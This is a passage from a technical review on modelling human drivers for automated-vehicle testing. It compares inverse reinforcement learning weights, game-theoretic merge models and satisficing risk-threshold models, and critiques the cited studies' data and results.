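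Le and Malikopoulos worked out in advance which weights the automated vehicle should use for each of 81 combinations of driver weights. They then ran 5,000 simulated encounters with varied drivers and starting positions. The vehicle stayed safe in 4,983 of them with the new method and in 4,981 with the older rule based on the angle. Where both methods were safe, the new one had a lower combined measure of time and energy in 79% of encounters, and the average improvement was 20.7%. The more detailed estimate of the driver therefore made almost no difference to safety. It may not explain the savings either, because the researchers had tuned only the new method to reduce time and energy.

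### A "full spectrum" of simulated drivers

In the later Delaware study of merging, Venkatesh and colleagues use simulated drivers for training as well as testing. They train a neural network to predict what the human driver will do, which takes many examples, and they generate most of these by simulating drivers with different weights. They say this captures "a full spectrum of possible actions for a human driver", from conservative to aggressive.

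They generated two datasets of merges. In the safe-strategy dataset, the automated vehicle used the planner from the intersection study against various drivers, and only 1% of the merges were unsafe. In the exploratory dataset, both cars behaved like simulated human drivers with random weights, and the automated vehicle took no special precautions.

The network receives both cars' positions, speeds and accelerations, but not the weights. It compresses the history of the encounter into four numbers, which it updates at every step. From these and the automated vehicle's acceleration, it predicts the human-driven vehicle's movement over the next ten steps, or two seconds. The planner's best acceleration depends on the driver's response, which itself depends on that acceleration. The software therefore starts from an acceleration of zero, predicts the response, finds the best acceleration given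 that response, and repeats both calculations a fixed number of times.

The predictions for the generated drivers were off by 0.17 metres (a root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight). Venkatesh and colleagues also trained a network on real ramp merges from NGSIM and showed its predictions for three cars. Its errors were 1.73, 1.92 and 2.62 metres along the road and 0.35 to 0.54 metres sideways. The errors along the road were 10 to 15 times larger than for the generated drivers, even though this network summarised the history in 24 numbers instead of four and predicted only one step ahead instead of ten.

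The comparison is rough because the real merges involved three cars and sideways movement, and the NGSIM data contain measurement errors. Still, one likely reason for the gap is that the generated drivers are unusually easy to predict. Each minimises a cost exactly, and they differ only in a few weights. Real drivers also get distracted, change their minds and respond to things outside the features.

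To test the planner, Venkatesh and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated merges for each of six settings, which differed in the network's training data and in $\rho$, a number representing the human driver's reaction delay. The planner calculates its closeness penalty as if each car were already $\rho$ seconds further along the road, so a larger $\rho$ makes the vehicle more cautious.

| Reaction delay $\rho$ | Safe merges, safe-strategy data | Safe merges, exploratory data |
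|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 4,984 | 4,578 |
| 0.8 s | 4,996 | 4,793 |
| 1.0 s | 5,000 | 4,971 |

At a delay of 0.6 seconds, switching from the safe-strategy data to the exploratory data raised the number of unsafe merges from 16 to 422. Raising the delay to 1.0 seconds cut unsafe merges to 0 with the safe-strategy data and 29 with the exploratory data. The table doesn't record how much time the more cautious vehicle lost.

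The exploratory data did worse, which is surprising because random behaviour from both cars should produce more varied encounters to learn from. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the network needed more training on these data. Another possibility is that the vehicle under test drives safely, so its merges look more like the safe-strategy data.

Venkatesh and colleagues do not report the ranges from which they drew the drivers' weights, so a reader cannot tell how aggressive the most aggressive drivers were, or whether they made up 60% of the test or 12%. This limits what one can conclude from even 5,000 safe merges. "Full spectrum" is accurate only in that some drivers pushed in and others held back, as two example merges in the study illustrate.

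Later merging work by members of the same group does not use cost weights. In *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Le, Chalaki and colleagues (2023) describe each driver by a single number, the delay with which the driver follows the car ahead, and estimate it during the encounter.

### Weights fitted to individual drivers

A modeller can take the range from recorded drivers instead of choosing it. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) learned separate weights for each of 100 drivers on US 101. They assume that a driver imagines several trajectories for the next five seconds, judges each one, and picks one with the probability given by the maximum entropy model. For each moment, they generated about 30 candidate trajectories, each combining a target speed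 within 5 m/s of the current speed with a choice to stay in the lane or move left or right.

The features cover speed, acceleration, jerk, and closeness to the cars in front and behind. Another feature measures courtesy by adding up how hard other cars would have to brake because of the driver's move. To calculate it, Huang and colleagues let the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths until the driver's car got too close, then had them brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model.

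Most drivers put a high weight on keeping clear of the cars in front and behind, while the weights on speed, comfort and courtesy varied more. One driver cared more about speed than comfort and disliked making others brake. The model predicted with nearly 75% probability that this driver would overtake on the right, because moving left would have slowed the car behind, and the driver did so. Another driver cared mainly about comfort, and the model predicted with 88% probability that this driver would stay in the lane, although the left lane was faster.

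Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and real positions after five seconds, using whichever of the model's three most probable trajectories came closest. The average error was 2.07 metres with separate weights for each driver and 2.68 metres with one set of weights for everyone. A standard rule-based model had an error of 4.50 metres, but it produced only one prediction per situation, so that comparison favours the learned weights.

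The advantage of personal weights may also be smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues divided each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of footage into 50 five-second pieces, which must overlap heavily to fit. They chose 35 pieces at random for training and tested on the other 15, so much of the driving used to test the personal weights had also been used to fit them. The shared weights were fitted to only 20 drivers and benefited less from this overlap.

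Personal weights were also more sensitive to errors in predicting the surrounding traffic. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded movements of nearby cars with forecasts, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres with personal weights, but only from 2.68 to 2.72 metres with shared ones. This matters for simulation, where there is no recording of the other cars' future movements.

These 100 sets of weights come from real people, but from a narrow sample. The drivers were all on one stretch of highway between 7:50 and 8:05 in the morning, and half of them changed lanes. A minute of driving may also reflect that morning's traffic more than the driver's habits. Huang and colleagues did not focus on ramp merges. They also caution that the learned weights only rank ready-made trajectories, and that it would take more research to know whether the weights could control a simulated car directly.

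A longer record of each driver helps with the problem of habits. In *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) used everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, recorded by instruments in the cars on routes the drivers chose. The 42 drivers in the main analysis each had 11 to 60 episodes of following another car for at least 30 seconds. Sheng and colleagues divided speed and following distance into five bands each and learned a weight for each of the 25 combinations, so the weights describe which combinations each driver prefers.

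They then sorted the drivers into four groups. One group liked to drive fast and close to the car ahead. Two groups preferred moderate speeds but differed in how much distance they kept. The last group preferred low speeds and short distances, which Sheng and colleagues describe as the usual strategy in heavy traffic, so its drivers may have had busier routes rather than a different temperament. As few as six episodes were enough to assign six of seven further drivers to the right group. The range comes from a small sample of real drivers and covers only car-following. How closely someone follows on an open highway may not predict whether they will let another car in.

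### Three styles from ten thousand vehicles

With a large dataset, researchers can first sort drivers into groups and then learn one set of weights for each group. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *HAD-Gen*, using drone recordings of highway traffic. They used the time gap and the inverse of the time to collision to label each part of a vehicle's journey as low, medium or high risk. A clustering algorithm then grouped the vehicles by the share of time they spent at each level, classing 7,776 as normal, 2,297 as cautious and only 7 as aggressive.

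Some of the learned weights make sense. The aggressive group preferred short time gaps to the car ahead, and the cautious group slightly preferred long ones. Others are hard to interpret as preferences. All three groups had a weight against speed, and it was strongest for the aggressive drivers (4.41, compared with 2.86 for the cautious and 1.36 for the normal ones). All three also appeared to favor sideways acceleration, the aggressive group most. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of abrupt lane changes.

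To turn the weights into simulated drivers, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which behavior scores well. In one kind of training, a single car learned while the others followed their recordings and reacted only when it got too close. In the other, all the cars learned together. The table gives the percentage of cars that collided when each style controlled every car in new recordings.

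| Training | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others follow recordings | 15.65% | 13.34% | 14.23% |
| All cars learn together | 13.61% | 6.91% | 3.22% |

The learned weights were the same in both rows, but the styles differed clearly in safety only when the cars learned together. A simulated driver's aggressiveness therefore depends on the training as well as the weights. Even when the cars learned together, 11.62% of the cautious ones left the road, compared with 2.08% of the normal ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the learned costs include no penalty for collisions or for leaving the road.

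The aggressive cars had the widest spread of speeds and usually stayed less than two seconds behind the car ahead, while the normal and cautious cars typically stayed about two seconds behind. Wang and colleagues suggest that testers could raise the share of aggressive drivers to create more dangerous traffic.

The normal and cautious styles are based on thousands of real vehicles, and the group sizes give some idea of how common each style was on that road. The aggressive style matters most for safety, but it is much less certain because it is based on only seven of the 10,080 vehicles. Those seven might be a distinct kind of driver, ordinary people in unusual situations, or errors in the recording.

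### People told how to behave

Experimenters can make up for the shortage of aggressive drivers by asking people to act aggressively. *Learning cycling styles using experimental trajectory data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andretta, 2022) did this with bicycles in Delft. Ten male students aged 23 to 28 rode the same route six times, twice in each of three styles. In the cautious style, they had to keep as far as possible from obstacles, road edges and other cyclists, never overtake, and avoid sudden acceleration. In the normal style, they rode as usual, and in the aggressive style, they tried to finish as quickly as possible without breaking the law or endangering anyone.

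With this design, unlike with recorded traffic, the researcher knows which style each rider was aiming for and can check whether the weights reflect it. Andretta cut the rides into 115 straight sections and 147 turns and learned a set of weights from each. The features were speeding up, slowing down, travel time, riding above or below the desired speed, and distance from the middle of the cycle path. She then averaged the weights for each style and used them to simulate sections she had held back. The table gives the average error in metres on the straight sections.

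| Weights learned from | Cautious riding | Normal riding | Aggressive riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious riding | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Normal riding | 0.84 | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| Aggressive riding | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The matching weights gave the smallest error in every column. They also differed in mostly sensible ways. Cautious riding produced higher weights on acceleration and on exceeding the desired speed, and aggressive riding produced a higher weight on travel time. But cautious riders seemed to care less about staying in the middle of the path, even though Andretta had told them to keep away from the edges. She suggests they may have been keeping clear of the neighbouring lane.

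Normal and aggressive riding were harder to tell apart in turns. Their weights did not differ significantly on any feature, and swapping them raised the error by only about 0.03 metres. Every rider has to slow down in a turn to stay upright, which leaves less room for personal style. Driving styles could also be harder to tell apart at a merge if heavy traffic leaves only one gap to aim for.

The statistical tests probably overstate how clearly the styles differ, because they treat all the sections as independent even though only ten people rode them. The range of styles doesn't represent the cycling population either, since the riders were similar in age and all of the same sex, and the experimenter decided how often each style appeared. The experiment does show that IRL can detect a deliberately created difference in style, but habitually aggressive people may not behave like students in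 a hurry, especially students who were told not to put anyone in danger.

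## The view that merging drivers are playing a game

A driver who pushes in at a merge may not mind being close to other cars, or may expect the other driver to brake. Most of the methods described so far cannot distinguish these explanations, because they take the other car's movement as given and attribute everything the driver does to the reward weights. Researchers who model merging as a game object that this mistakes a strategy, such as counting on the other driver to brake, for a preference about how close to drive.

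### A merge with two decision-makers

Suppose the ramp driver can merge or wait, and the main-road driver can give way or hold their speed. The ramp driver's penalty for lost time is 1 for merging and 5 for waiting. The main-road driver's penalty for giving way is 2. Both drivers also dislike being close to each other. Closeness scores 1 if the ramp driver merges and the other gives way, 4 if the ramp driver merges and the other holds their speed, and 0 if the ramp driver waits. If both drivers give closeness a weight of 2, their total penalties are as follows, with the ramp driver's first.

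| | Main-road driver gives way | Main-road driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp driver merges | 3, 4 | 9, 8 |
| Ramp driver waits | 5, 2 | 5, 0 |

The ramp driver does better to merge if the other driver gives way (3 instead of 5) and to wait if the other driver doesn't (5 instead of 9). This holds for any weight on closeness between 1 and 4, so in that range the decision depends on what the ramp driver expects the other driver to do.

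Suppose a ramp driver merges in seven out of ten such meetings, and a modeller fits the weight on closeness with the maximum entropy model. The weight is 3.15 if the modeller assumes the driver always expected the other to give way, 1.26 if the driver expected either response with equal probability, and 0.79 if the driver always expected the other to hold their speed. The modeller could therefore infer either a fairly careful driver or a pushy one from the same record, depending on which expectation they assume.

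*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) raises this objection to a common way of learning the weights. Researchers often learn them for one driver at a time and assume that driver knew the other car's recorded path in advance. If the main-road car braked because the merging driver barged in, the model treats the resulting gap as one that would have opened anyway, which makes the merging driver look careful.

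### Four ways to play the same merge

A modeller who accepts the objection has to specify how each driver forms expectations about the other. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one driver commits to an action and the other responds to it. If the ramp driver leads, they can merge at a cost of 3, knowing that the other driver will give way. If the main-road driver leads, they hold their speed and the ramp driver waits. The two cases use the same weights and differ only in who leads.

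Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, use this structure for a person driving behind an automated vehicle. They learn the person's weights from driving-simulator recordings, then let the automated vehicle lead. In their model, the person responds to the vehicle but never tries to influence it. This assumption is reasonable for car-following, but at a merge a person may well speed up to discourage the other car from going first.

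If the drivers choose simultaneously, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither driver would gain by changing alone. This merge has two such pairs. In one, the ramp driver merges and the other driver gives way, and in the other, the ramp driver waits and the other driver holds speed. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, with the ramp driver merging one time in three and the other giving way two times in three. The theory doesn't determine which of the three will happen.

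Drivers could use a shared signal to decide who goes first. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) discusses correlated equilibrium, in which both players' choices depend on such a signal and neither gains by ignoring it. At a merge, the signal might be which car is on course to arrive first.

A different approach gives each driver a limited depth of reasoning. A level-0 driver doesn't think about how others will respond, a level-1 driver responds to an imagined level-0 driver, and a level-2 driver responds to an imagined level-1 driver. If level-0 ramp drivers merge and level-0 main-road drivers hold their speed, then level-1 ramp drivers wait and level-1 main-road drivers give way. Level-2 drivers expect the other driver to yield, so they merge or hold their speed. Two level-1 drivers who meet will therefore both hesitate, while two level-2 drivers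 will head for a collision.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated a forced merge with drivers of this kind in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*. Level-0 drivers treated other cars as stationary obstacles. All levels had the same reward, but level-1 drivers were cautious and level-2 drivers were aggressive. Cautious and aggressive driving can therefore arise from the same reward weights. The automated vehicle initially assigned equal probability to levels 1 and 2, updated these probabilities as it observed the other car, and merged ahead of the level-1 driver but behind the level-2 driver.

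Quantal response equilibrium allows for mistakes. Each driver favours the action with the lower expected cost but sometimes takes the other one, and each driver's expectations match the other's actual probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the ramp driver merges and $q$ the probability that the main-road driver gives way. Merging has an expected cost of $3q + 9(1-q) = 9 - 6q$, compared with 5 for waiting. Giving way has an expected cost of $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$, compared with $8p$ for holding speed. With the same exponential rule as in the maximum entropy model, this gives

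$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4 - 6q}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2 - 6p}} .$$

Both equations must hold at once, and three solutions satisfy them. In one, the ramp driver merges 85% of the time and the other driver gives way 96% of the time. In another, these figures are 4% and 15%, and the third solution lies in between. Halving every weight leaves one solution, in which the ramp driver merges 43% of the time and the other gives way 57% of the time. The drivers then try to take the same space in about 18% of meetings. The overall size of the weights therefore also affects how often two simulated drivers misjudge each other.

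Quantal response equilibrium is hard to compute in large games, so Aguirre Salazar and colleagues instead propose a model in which each player responds, with some randomness, to the other's most recent action. This model has exactly one solution for the long-run frequencies of the actions, which makes the weights easier to fit. They tested the method on artificial games and simulated traffic rather than on recordings of people.

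### Separating the decision from the trajectory

Levine and Koltun's local expansion cannot use a driver's decision to go first or yield. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by learning the decision and the trajectory separately. They used 80 ramp merges from the I-80 part of NGSIM for training and another 54 for testing. A merging driver could go in front of the main-road car or behind it, and a main-road driver could pass or yield.

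They first used the local expansion to learn a separate set of trajectory weights for each of these four choices. The features included speed, acceleration, jerk, distance from other cars, and closeness to a goal ahead of or behind the other car. They then found the lowest-cost trajectory for each choice. A second maximum entropy model predicted the choice from that cost and from how the direction between the two cars would change.

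This gives one merging driver two sets of weights, one for merging in front and one for merging behind. Sun and colleagues suggest that a driver who has decided to merge behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. That is plausible, but the weights then no longer describe a fixed driving style.

They measured the predictions with an error score that penalises giving a low probability to what really happened, raising false alarms about aggressive manoeuvres, and failing to anticipate dangerous ones. Their method had the lowest total error, 0.205, compared with 0.236 for a neural network and 0.255 for a hidden Markov model, an older statistical technique. But it did worst on the first penalty, which is probably the most relevant one for simulating people, with 0.112 compared with 0.056 for the neural network. The predicted trajectories were close to the real ones, with an average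 error of 0.62 metres over 20 test cases.

The method also takes the other car's future path as an input. An automated vehicle's planner can supply this because the path is its own plan, but a simulated driver in a test has no access to that plan.

### Courtesy as part of the cost

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, stay closer to the ordinary weighted cost. They add a feature for the inconvenience a driver causes somebody else:

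$$f_{\text{courtesy}} = \max\{0,\; C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{other}}^{\text{alt}}\} .$$

Here $C_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's cost, and $C_{\text{other}}^{\text{alt}}$ is what that cost would have been in some better situation. There are three such situations: the first car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. The feature never falls below zero, so a driver gets no credit for making the other driver better off than in the alternative.

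In the two-by-two merge, the main-road driver's cost is 4 if they give way to a merging car and 0 if the ramp is empty, so the courtesy term for merging is 4. With a courtesy weight $m$, the ramp driver's total cost of merging is $3 + 4m$. Once $m$ exceeds 0.5, the ramp driver waits even though they expect the main-road driver to give way. Someone who ignored courtesy would attribute the waiting to a stronger dislike of being close to other cars.

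Sun and colleagues fitted two cost functions to the same 100 left lane changes on I-80, one with the courtesy feature and one without, and tested both on another 53. They held the weight on reaching the target lane at 1. Adding courtesy cut the weight on keeping to the desired speed from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000. The drivers seem to be in a hurry when courtesy is left out, but seem to care mainly about smoothness and not inconveniencing others when it is included.

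Trajectories generated with courtesy in the cost function were closer to the real ones in the 53 test cases, and left more space for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues point out that an extra feature is bound to improve the fit to the training data, so the test cases are better evidence. But they don't establish that the drivers were being considerate, because cutting in close also puts the merging driver at risk of being hit from behind. A purely selfish cost function that described this risk better might explain the same behaviour.

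### Inferring the depth of reasoning

Tian and colleagues learn the weights and each driver's level of reasoning together. The level is hidden, so they start by treating all levels as equally likely and update after each action. If a level-2 driver would take the observed action 60% of the time and a level-1 driver 20% of the time, one such action raises the odds of level 2 over level 1 to three to one, and a second raises them to nine to one. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, averaged over the levels, and repeats both steps.

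The study used 30 forced merges from the INTERACTION dataset for training and 15 for testing, with features for progress, comfort and safety. The first baseline assumed that every driver reasons at level 1. The second was a leader-follower model that gave each driver the other's recorded path.

Tian and colleagues ran every method from 15 random sets of starting weights. With each driver's level inferred, the merging drivers balanced all three features, while the main-road drivers cared mostly about progress and comfort, which makes sense if drivers with the right of way leave safety to the others. With every driver fixed at level 1, both groups seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. With drivers modelled as leaders and followers, the weights for the main-road drivers settled into two clusters, one emphasising safety and the other progress. A modeller who ran that method only once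 could have concluded either that these drivers were cautious or that they were in a hurry, depending on the starting weights.

Each method then regenerated the test merges. The method with inferred levels reproduced 93% of the decisions about who yields, compared with 73% when every driver was level 1 and 60% for the leader-follower model. In one example, the two level-1 drivers both tried to yield, as they do in the two-by-two merge.

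With 15 test merges, these percentages would correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct, so the lead over the better baseline is about three merges. Tian and colleagues also assume that a driver's level stays constant throughout an encounter, although they noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the upper hand at the start.

They argue that real people rarely behave as equilibrium theory predicts, but neither of their baselines was an equilibrium model. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared equilibrium models with models based on levels of reasoning, using recordings from a busy urban intersection. A Nash equilibrium with random errors fitted the choice of manoeuvre better. Each model's performance also depended strongly on the situation, so the best model for an intersection may not be the best for a ramp.

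### Learned costs for cutting in

Song combines IRL with quantal response equilibrium to predict cut-ins in the highD dataset. One driver can cut in or stay in their lane, and the driver they would cut in front of can yield or maintain speed. To count as a cut-in opportunity, a gap must be between 1 and 4.5 seconds long, among other criteria. Song compares the model with an earlier game whose costs come from the Intelligent Driver Model and from the braking needed to avoid a crash.

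Song's Base model uses measurements from the current moment. The Enhanced model adds indicators such as whether a gap is dangerous, and the Advanced model adds the recent history of the encounter. The Hybrid model adds short simulations of what would happen next. In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of real cut-ins that the model predicted.

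| Model | Accuracy | Cut-in precision | Cut-in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| Enhanced | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Advanced | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Hybrid | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |
| Physics-based benchmark | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |

The Enhanced model has the highest precision but misses three quarters of cut-ins. The Advanced model has the highest recall, but more than half of the cut-ins it predicts don't happen. Always predicting that nobody cuts in would be 78.5% accurate, which is better than all five models. Song explains that the training deliberately gave extra weight to the rarer cut-ins, which lowered overall accuracy.

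The benchmark's precision of 4.4% is hard to reconcile with its other results. It recognised 39.0% of cut-ins and 74.3% of the cases where the driver stayed. If cut-ins made up 21.5% of the test cases, as they did in the data overall, its precision should have been about 29%. The learned models would still be ahead, but by much less than in the table.

These results also provide little evidence about whether drivers play a game. In the Base, Enhanced and Advanced models, Song gives cutting in the same value whether or not the other driver yields. The probability of yielding then cancels out of the calculation, so the model reduces to one driver choosing between two options. The comparison is therefore mainly between learned and hand-designed costs. Several weights in the Base model are also exactly 2, the largest value Song allowed, so they reflect that limit as well as the drivers' preferences.

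### Testing the game on unseen drivers

To test whether the game itself helps, a researcher has to change only the game. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, using recordings from four intersections in Washington, D.C. They gave each simulated driver a cost function with terms for speed, staying in lane, smoothness and distance from others, then modelled the interaction between drivers in three ways. In the game version, each driver's plan is the best response to everyone else's. In the independent version, each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the others. In the cooperative version, the drivers jointly minimise their total cost.

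Khakpour and colleagues fitted ten parameters for each of 819 vehicles, separately for each version. The average position error was 1.00 metres for the game, 1.03 for independent drivers and 1.05 for cooperative ones. With their parameters free to adjust, all three versions could fit the recordings about equally well.

The difference appeared when they predicted the positions of vehicles left out of the fitting, using average parameters from similar vehicles and only the planned route. The table gives the position error in metres, with separate columns for vehicles with and without a nearby vehicle to interact with. It includes Wu and colleagues' sampling method as a standard IRL model.

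| Model | All vehicles | Interacting | Not interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent drivers | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative drivers | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Standard IRL | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |

Modelling drivers as players in a game, rather than as independent, reduced the error by 0.47 metres for interacting vehicles and by only 0.07 metres for the rest. This is good evidence that anticipation matters, because the advantage is largest where drivers have someone to respond to, but the advantage is small, about 6% of the error. When the models were given each vehicle's final position, but not when it would get there, the differences between them were no longer significant.

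Some of the game model's advantage may come from better forecasts rather than from strategy. The independent drivers plan as if everyone else heads for their destination and ignores other traffic. A driver who predicted others more sensibly, without reasoning about how they would respond, might do nearly as well as the game model. The comparison with standard IRL is harder to interpret because that model also differs in other ways, such as using a single set of weights for all drivers. Khakpour and colleagues present the equilibrium as a way of resolving conflicts and "not as a claim that drivers solve games".

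Their data come from city intersections, most with traffic lights, where signals and turning lanes settle many conflicts in advance. The game might matter more on a ramp, where two drivers have to work out for themselves who goes first. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that it does, but they come from far fewer encounters.

### Whether an aggressive driver stays aggressive

Changing the assumption about how drivers interact can improve prediction only slightly while changing the learned weights a lot. At the Washington intersections, models with different assumptions fit almost equally well, which shows that adjustable parameters can make up for the difference. In the merges that Tian and colleagues studied, the weights learned for the same main-road drivers mainly favored progress and comfort under one assumption and safety and comfort under another. Whether a weight indicates aggressive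 driving therefore depends on the game assumed when learning it.

This causes trouble if a tester moves weights from one model to another. The ramp driver who merged in seven out of ten meetings has a learned closeness weight of 3.15 under the assumption that they always expected the other driver to give way, and 0.79 under the assumption that they expected the other driver to hold their speed. A driver with the 3.15 weight would almost never merge in a simulation where drivers expect others to hold their speed. A driver with the 0.79 weight would merge 96% of the time in a simulation where drivers expect others to give way.

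Keeping drivers in the same order from conservative to aggressive might be enough to produce a range of styles, even if their weights changed with the assumed game. The order would stay the same if everyone had the same expectations, but people probably don't. Suppose a second ramp driver merges in only half of the meetings and always expects the other driver to hold their speed. This driver's weight on closeness is 1, well below the 3.15 of the driver who merges more often but expects others to give way, so the driver who merges less often minds closeness less. None of these studies reports whether individual drivers stay in the same order when the assumed game changes.

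## Driver models that do without a weighted cost

In game-theoretic models, drivers anticipate each other, but each still picks the action with the lowest weighted cost. Human-factors researchers, who study how people perceive and control machines, object that real drivers keep to a plan as long as it feels safe enough, and change it when it doesn't, instead of looking for the best action. They also argue that drivers use their speed to show others what they intend. Machine-learning researchers object because they want simulated drivers to learn directly from recordings, without anyone deciding in advance which features matter.

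### Two people and one merge point

Much of the human-factors case rests on a driving-simulator experiment in which two people merge and neither has right of way. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) describes the experiment, which had nine pairs of participants with an average age of 25. The members of each pair sat in the same room with a screen between them and music in their headphones, and each saw both cars from above.

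Each trial began in a 50-metre tunnel, where the cars drove themselves at constant speeds while the participants watched. They gained control when both cars had left the tunnel, 50 metres before the merge point. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and the steering wheel vibrated if their speed drifted. After a crash, they had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than a whole trial.

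Siebinga and colleagues varied the cars' starting speeds and their projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. The cars started at about 10 m/s, either at equal speeds or with one car 0.8 m/s faster. The projected headway was 0, 2 or 4 metres, and the cars were 4.5 metres long, so they would always collide unless a driver acted. Each pair drove 11 combinations ten times. Of the 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision.

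Each extra metre of projected headway roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first, while being 0.8 m/s faster divided the odds by about 15. A faster driver therefore needed a projected lead of about 2.4 metres to have an even chance. Much of this disadvantage comes from the faster car's starting position. It gains about 4 metres during the five-second approach, so if both cars are on course to arrive level, it leaves the tunnel 4 metres behind. With a projected lead of 4 metres, it leaves the tunnel level with the other car, but its fitted chance of going first is above 80%, so the participants didn't go by starting position alone.

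Who was driving mattered much less. In ten of the combinations, one car had some advantage in position or speed. In five of those ten, the same car went first in every collision-free trial, whichever pair was driving, and in a sixth there was one exception. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that individual preferences affect who goes first only when the cars are closely matched. They also criticise a study of real merges for labelling main-road drivers rude when they passed and courteous when they slowed down, since the cars' initial positions and speeds could have decided the outcome.

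That is a fair warning against inferring driving style from who went first, but it isn't evidence against using weights to model drivers. In the go-or-yield example too, drivers with very different weights would all go first if they had a big enough head start. The experiment also left little room for differences in style, since the participants had nothing to gain from hurrying and were told to keep their speed.

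### Blocks of constant acceleration

The participants' speed traces consist largely of straight lines, many of them forming triangles. Drivers pressed a pedal to some level, held it there, and then switched abruptly to another level. Siebinga and colleagues take this as evidence that drivers stick to a decision and reconsider only when something prompts them to. They connect this behaviour with satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A driver who continuously minimised the squared difference from a desired speed would adjust the pedal gradually, so the speed trace would curve.

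This is good evidence against continuous optimisation, but people could still optimise occasionally. The driver in the earlier worked example picks one acceleration by minimising a weighted cost, then holds it for two seconds, which produces a straight speed trace.

Many participants accelerated or braked as soon as they gained control. In most trials without a collision, one driver's first action was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. While still in the tunnel, they had apparently formed matching ideas about who would go first. When neither driver had an advantage, they took about 1.6 seconds to get off the collision course. Each metre of projected lead for the driver who went first shortened this by a quarter of a second. Siebinga and colleagues present these results as a problem for game theory, but the compatible first actions also fit a correlated equilibrium in which the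 cars' positions and speeds are the shared signal.

Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may have coordinated unusually well because each participant merged 110 times with the same partner. They also note that the view from above makes speeds easier to judge and that real ramps have rules about who gives way. But they point out that an earlier study found similar blocks of constant input among truck drivers, so the pattern is probably not an artefact of this simulator.

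### A plan, a belief and a limit on risk

*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) uses satisficing in a framework that simulates two drivers at once. Each driver has a plan, reveals it through the car's motion, and forms a belief about where the other car is going. Together, the plan and belief imply a risk of collision, and the driver changes the plan only when this risk exceeds a personal threshold. A driver with a low threshold acts early, while one with a high threshold carries on and benefits from the other's caution, so the threshold sets how conservative or aggressive a driver is.

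Siebinga's thesis *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (2024), which collects this work, presents the framework partly as a response to how poorly an IRL driver fit recorded highway traffic. The version fitted to the experiment appears in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024), and its preprint, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), gives the equations.

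The plan is a constant acceleration for the next six seconds. The simulated driver chooses the one that minimises

$$c = \sum_{t} (v_t - v_d)^2 + a_t^2 ,$$

where $v_t$ is the speed, $v_d$ the desired speed and $a_t$ the acceleration. The other car does not appear in this formula. It matters only through the limit on risk, which rules out some accelerations.

The belief is a forecast of the other car's position. The simulated driver observes that car's position $p_0$, its speed $v_0$ (with some error) and its average acceleration $\bar a$ over the last four seconds, and expects it to be at

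$$p_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar a t^2$$

after $t$ seconds. A bell curve around this position represents the uncertainty. It gets wider further into the future, and wider still if the other car has been speeding up and slowing down inconsistently. A second, broader curve allows for surprises such as an emergency stop. Drivers can signal through their speed because the forecast depends on it. If a driver has braked at an average of 1 m/s², the other expects that car to be 8 metres further back in four seconds than it would be at its current speed, and may no longer see a reason to slow down.

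The risk is the probability that the driver will collide with the other car by carrying out the plan. Each driver has an upper and a lower risk threshold. When the risk exceeds the upper threshold, the driver looks for a new acceleration that brings the risk below 80% of the lower threshold. Once the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver plans a return to the desired speed. Both thresholds shift slightly with the cars' relative position and speed, mainly to give the driver behind more reason to act.

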